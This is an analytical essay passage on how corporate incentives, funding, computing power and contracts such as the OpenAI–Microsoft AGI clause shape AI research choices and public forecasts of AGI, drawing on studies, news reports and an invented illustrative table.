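Protecting their reputation is a third motive for companies to withhold research. In the model, R is negative for a paper that embarrasses the company, so the company withholds it even if rivals would learn nothing from it. Both this motive and competition could explain why DeepMind reportedly held back work that showed weaknesses in Google's models.

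An earlier dispute at Google is easier to interpret because it was over a paper that contained no technique a rival could copy. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. The paper mostly reviewed existing research on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

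Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. A conference published the paper the following March, which suggests it met normal academic standards, although Dean's criticism of the omissions could still have been fair.

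Later in December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on "sensitive topics" and, in at least three cases, had asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light. This makes it more likely that reputation mattered in Gebru's case too. Dean said that Google supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process.

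A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. Wired reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the company had become more reluctant to publish such research. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, told colleagues in a parting message that his team faced a conflict between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI told Wired that the team does rigorous work, including on possible disruption, and that the company had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist.

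A forecast of job losses wouldn't help Google or Anthropic train a better model, so the wish to keep technical knowledge from competitors can't explain withholding it. Fear of AGI can't easily explain it either, because someone worried that AI will replace most workers within a few years would normally want governments to see the forecast as early as possible.

Companies also differ in what they think will damage them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The warning may have helped Anthropic's image as the company that is honest about risks, and it advertised how capable Amodei expects its products to become.

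## Funding and employers as explanations of research choices

Competition mainly affects what companies publish, but funding and employers can also determine what researchers study. A company may fund one topic over another, a university may lack the chips for an experiment, or a manager may assign a project. These constraints can apply whatever the researcher expects of AGI. The evidence comes largely from papers, their acknowledgements and their code, which show what researchers did but not what they expected.

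### Company grants and sponsorship

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked up who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They used Scopus, a publication database that collects funders' names mainly from acknowledgements. They checked by hand the funders that appeared on more than ten papers and counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit, so "Big Tech" in the title covers companies of any size. They then used software to match the rarer names to the companies on their list.

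Industry funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020. The share had dropped to 9% by 2022, which Gnewuch and Ruas report as a relative fall of 14%. The data end in 2022, so the fall covers only two years and came almost entirely before ChatGPT. The number of industry-funded papers may still have risen if the total grew fast enough. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the share fell because companies were moving to preprints and their own websites, and cutting costs.

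Papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no recorded funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from five years have at least 570 citations each. Dividing this index by the number of papers gives a lower percentage for a larger group, even if its papers are just as good. The publicly funded group was five times the size of the industry-funded one, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

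Funding probably explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and treat it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is normally the square of the correlation, or about 2% here.

They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular. Its papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average for all three groups. But papers in the other two groups cited their own group at rates even further above the average. The evidence on topics is also modest. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, compared with 75% in publicly funded ones and 72% in the rest.

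None of this shows that a company's money changed what anyone studied. A company that gives a grant to a well-known language researcher may be paying for work already under way. A better test would follow researchers before and after their first company grant and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed one.

### Access to computing power

Companies had most of the people and equipment in AI well before ChatGPT. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021 they spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

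Since then, companies have continued to produce most notable models, but where new PhDs go has changed. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from companies and one from a university. In the United States and Canada, the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia. It says that industry's share stayed flat, but it seems to mean the number of PhDs who went to industry. Boston's blog post about the same report, *AI in Academia*, gives industry's share as 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, so about 77 went to industry in each year.

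AGI forecasts were getting shorter in those years, so one might have expected industry's share to rise if expecting AGI soon draws people to companies. But the figures don't show what new graduates preferred, because companies may have wanted fewer of them.

Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether academics leave topics that need a lot of computing power. They counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers from purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. In a sample of 2,333 NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with company authors reported using hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

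The link could have other causes. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics may leave heavily explored areas because they find fewer new scientific ideas there. But many researchers told Nur Ahmed, who co-wrote the MIT research on industry's growing share, that they had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with companies.

Academics who can't train large models often study the ones that companies release. In 2021, 65 NeurIPS papers, about 3% of the total, studied or used Google's BERT language model or its close relatives. Google made this work possible by releasing BERT in 2018. An academic who thinks scaling will produce AGI and one who thinks it won't may both test the same free model, because neither can afford to train a new one.

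### Projects that employers choose

Academics' choice of topics would reveal less about their own beliefs if they had adopted companies' habits as companies came to dominate AI. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, looked for such a shift in about 9,250 papers with public code, from computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Academic teams wrote roughly 80% of the papers, mixed teams 15% and company teams 5%.

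Academic and company teams still differed clearly. Academic papers covered a wider range of topics, and papers with a company author more often combined topics in familiar ways. Academics also seemed to treat code mostly as a supplement to the paper, while companies documented theirs better and had more people working on it. About 23% of academic preprints had reached full publication, compared with 14% of those from mixed teams and 5% of those from companies. The low figures for all three groups suggest that matching preprints to published versions missed many conference papers, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

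Mixed teams were the exception, as their topics resembled those of companies. Houssard concludes that any convergence is happening through these collaborations. But the study compares groups rather than years, so it can't show whether academics' and companies' topics used to differ more.

A company partner may have steered the academics towards its preferred topics, or academics who already liked those topics may have been more likely to find company partners. Comparing papers that the same academics wrote with and without company co-authors would help separate these explanations. Academics have a reason to accept some steering, because the mixed teams in Houssard's sample did best on both citations and the popularity of their code.

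Employers have more direct control than funders over what researchers work on. Reorganisations such as Google DeepMind's shift towards products in 2023 could be useful to study because they change many people's projects at once without first changing what they believe. If researchers who expect AGI soon and those who expect it much later were equally likely to change topic when their team was reassigned, the employer's decision would explain the change better than their expectations would.

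### Alignment grants from people who expect AGI

A researcher may also work on alignment because a funder expects AGI. Several funders have paid for work on AI safety because they think very powerful AI could arrive within decades and might be catastrophic.

| Date | Funder | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute, mostly with Elon Musk's money | About $7 million | 37 research teams |
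| March 2017 | Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google | $10 million | Academics, nonprofits and individual researchers |
| February 2025 | Coefficient Giving | About $40 million planned over five months | Technical safety researchers |

Some of these funders have published their expectations. When OpenAI announced the 2023 grants, it said superintelligence could arrive within ten years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Coefficient Giving, published a median forecast of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The foundation announced its $40 million programme after that change, but by then it had more money and more applicants, so her new forecast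 can't fully explain the programme.

A student with no opinion on AGI could take a grant for alignment research because it pays for a PhD. The student's topic would then depend on the funder's expectations about AGI rather than the student's own. If 200 students did this, a few people at a foundation would have changed what those students work on without changing the students' forecasts. The number of alignment papers would rise, but a survey of their authors might find no link between belief and topic.

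Funders could also make researchers' expectations seem to influence their choice of work more than they do. If funders prefer applicants who share their worries, researchers who expect AGI soon will be more likely to get alignment jobs, even if others want those jobs just as much. Applicants also have a reason to sound more worried than they are.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund offers a possible test. The fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed about $130 million across all its causes by mid-2022. That September it published its estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind substantially. In November Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AGI, and the money stopped. If the alignment researchers it had funded left the subject more often than those with other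 funders, at least some of them had stayed because of the funding. ChatGPT's release the same month should have affected both groups.

These grants probably matter in alignment research because the field is small, but they can hardly explain what most AI researchers do. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 (Fortune, 2025), over 300 times the $40 million programme.

### Raising money with forecasts of AGI

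People can also state expectations about AGI because doing so brings in money. OpenAI's leaders gave Musk some of their earliest timelines while they were asking for computing power or reporting on talks with investors. Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after its launch. Investors had no product to assess, so they were paying for the founders' reputations and the chance that such a system is possible.

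A company that says it is building AGI can also attract researchers who want to work on AGI, and they may accept shares that are worth little unless the company succeeds.

Funding can distort what the public hears about AGI even when every founder is honest. Suppose ten founders expect AGI at dates between 2028 and 2060, and investors back the three with the earliest dates. Those three can then hire staff and give interviews, while the other seven go back to their old jobs. The public hears only the three earliest forecasts, which make AGI look much closer than the ten founders think it is on average.

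### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years, a declaration of AGI also had contractual consequences. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune. The $100 billion definition of AGI reported in the press came from a 2023 agreement, and the figure was roughly the maximum profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled.

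OpenAI and Microsoft both had money at stake in what people believed about AGI. OpenAI could strengthen its bargaining position by suggesting that AGI was near, although the profit test would have made an early declaration hard to defend. Microsoft stood to lose from such a declaration. In February 2025, Satya Nadella dismissed companies' own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His criticism may have been correct, but he was also protecting Microsoft's rights.

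The clause may reflect what Microsoft and OpenAI expected in 2019. Rights that apply after AGI matter little to a company that doesn't expect AGI and a great deal to one that does, so the two may have found the clause easy to agree on because they disagreed about how likely AGI was. Microsoft could also have taken AGI seriously and accepted the clause because OpenAI insisted.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. OpenAI therefore had less to gain from a declaration. But once the panel agreed, OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods,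 which would otherwise last through 2030.

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It also says that Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right about the payments, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happened to Microsoft's rights to confidential methods.

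If OpenAI's leaders talked about AGI partly to gain leverage over Microsoft, they should have talked about it less after the amendment. OpenAI did use the term less in the principles it published that month, but it could have had many other reasons.

### Are statements about AGI marketing?

Critics have a reasonable case that AGI forecasts are marketing. Investors can't check a forecast in advance, and a chief executive who moves the predicted date back a year seldom has to return their money. Even when companies warn that AI could be catastrophic, they are telling customers that their product is powerful.

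Defenders reply that many people held these beliefs before there was much money in them. Shane Legg, for example, gave much the same date for AGI in 2011 and in 2023, even though Google bought DeepMind in between. As a co-founder, he always had some stake in the forecast, but if he had been choosing dates to please investors, he would probably have changed them as his investors changed. Kokotajlo's median forecast had reached 2030 before he worked for OpenAI.

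Defenders also point to people outside the labs, such as Bengio and the many academics in the UCL survey who thought AGI inevitable.

This reply is convincing against the claim that companies invented the belief to sell products, but it helps much less in judging the date a particular chief executive predicts. Many outsiders agree that AGI is possible without agreeing that it will arrive in two years, and a company could exaggerate a belief that its leaders sincerely hold. Outsiders also aren't fully independent. They use the labs' models and read their claims, and those who run nonprofits have to persuade donors that the problem is urgent.

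### Separating sorting from persuasion

The large surveys included too few people from frontier labs to show whether lab staff expect AGI sooner than academics do. If they do, the gap could come from sorting, where people with short timelines choose the labs, or from persuasion, where colleagues, better information or a financial stake shorten people's timelines after they arrive. Telling these apart would require forecasts from the same people before and after some of them joined a lab.

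| Invented group | Median forecast before | Median forecast two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a frontier lab | 2036 | 2031 | 5 years earlier |
| Stayed at a university | 2046 | 2043 | 3 years earlier |

The groups' expectations were ten years apart before anyone changed jobs, so sorting accounts for ten years of the 12-year gap. News about AI presumably shifted everyone's expectations by about three years. The remaining two years of the gap are a rough estimate of the effect of working at the lab.

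Even this design could misclassify an employer's influence as sorting, because someone preparing for a job at Anthropic may adopt the views of people there a year before the interview. Applicants who received an offer and turned it down would be a better comparison group than academics in general. Asking people again after they leave would also help. If someone predicts a later date for AGI as soon as they have sold their shares, that would look more like the effect of money than of inside knowledge.

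Parts of such a record already exist. Kokotajlo made dated forecasts before, during and after his time at OpenAI, but he is only one person. Some of Gates's interviewees, and some of the 49 people who gave forecasts in both 2016 and 2019, may have since joined a frontier lab. Forecasting websites also keep dated predictions from their users, a few of whom now work at labs. Matching these records to job histories and asking the same people again would cost far less than starting a new panel, but so few of them may have changed employer that the study could detect only a large effect.
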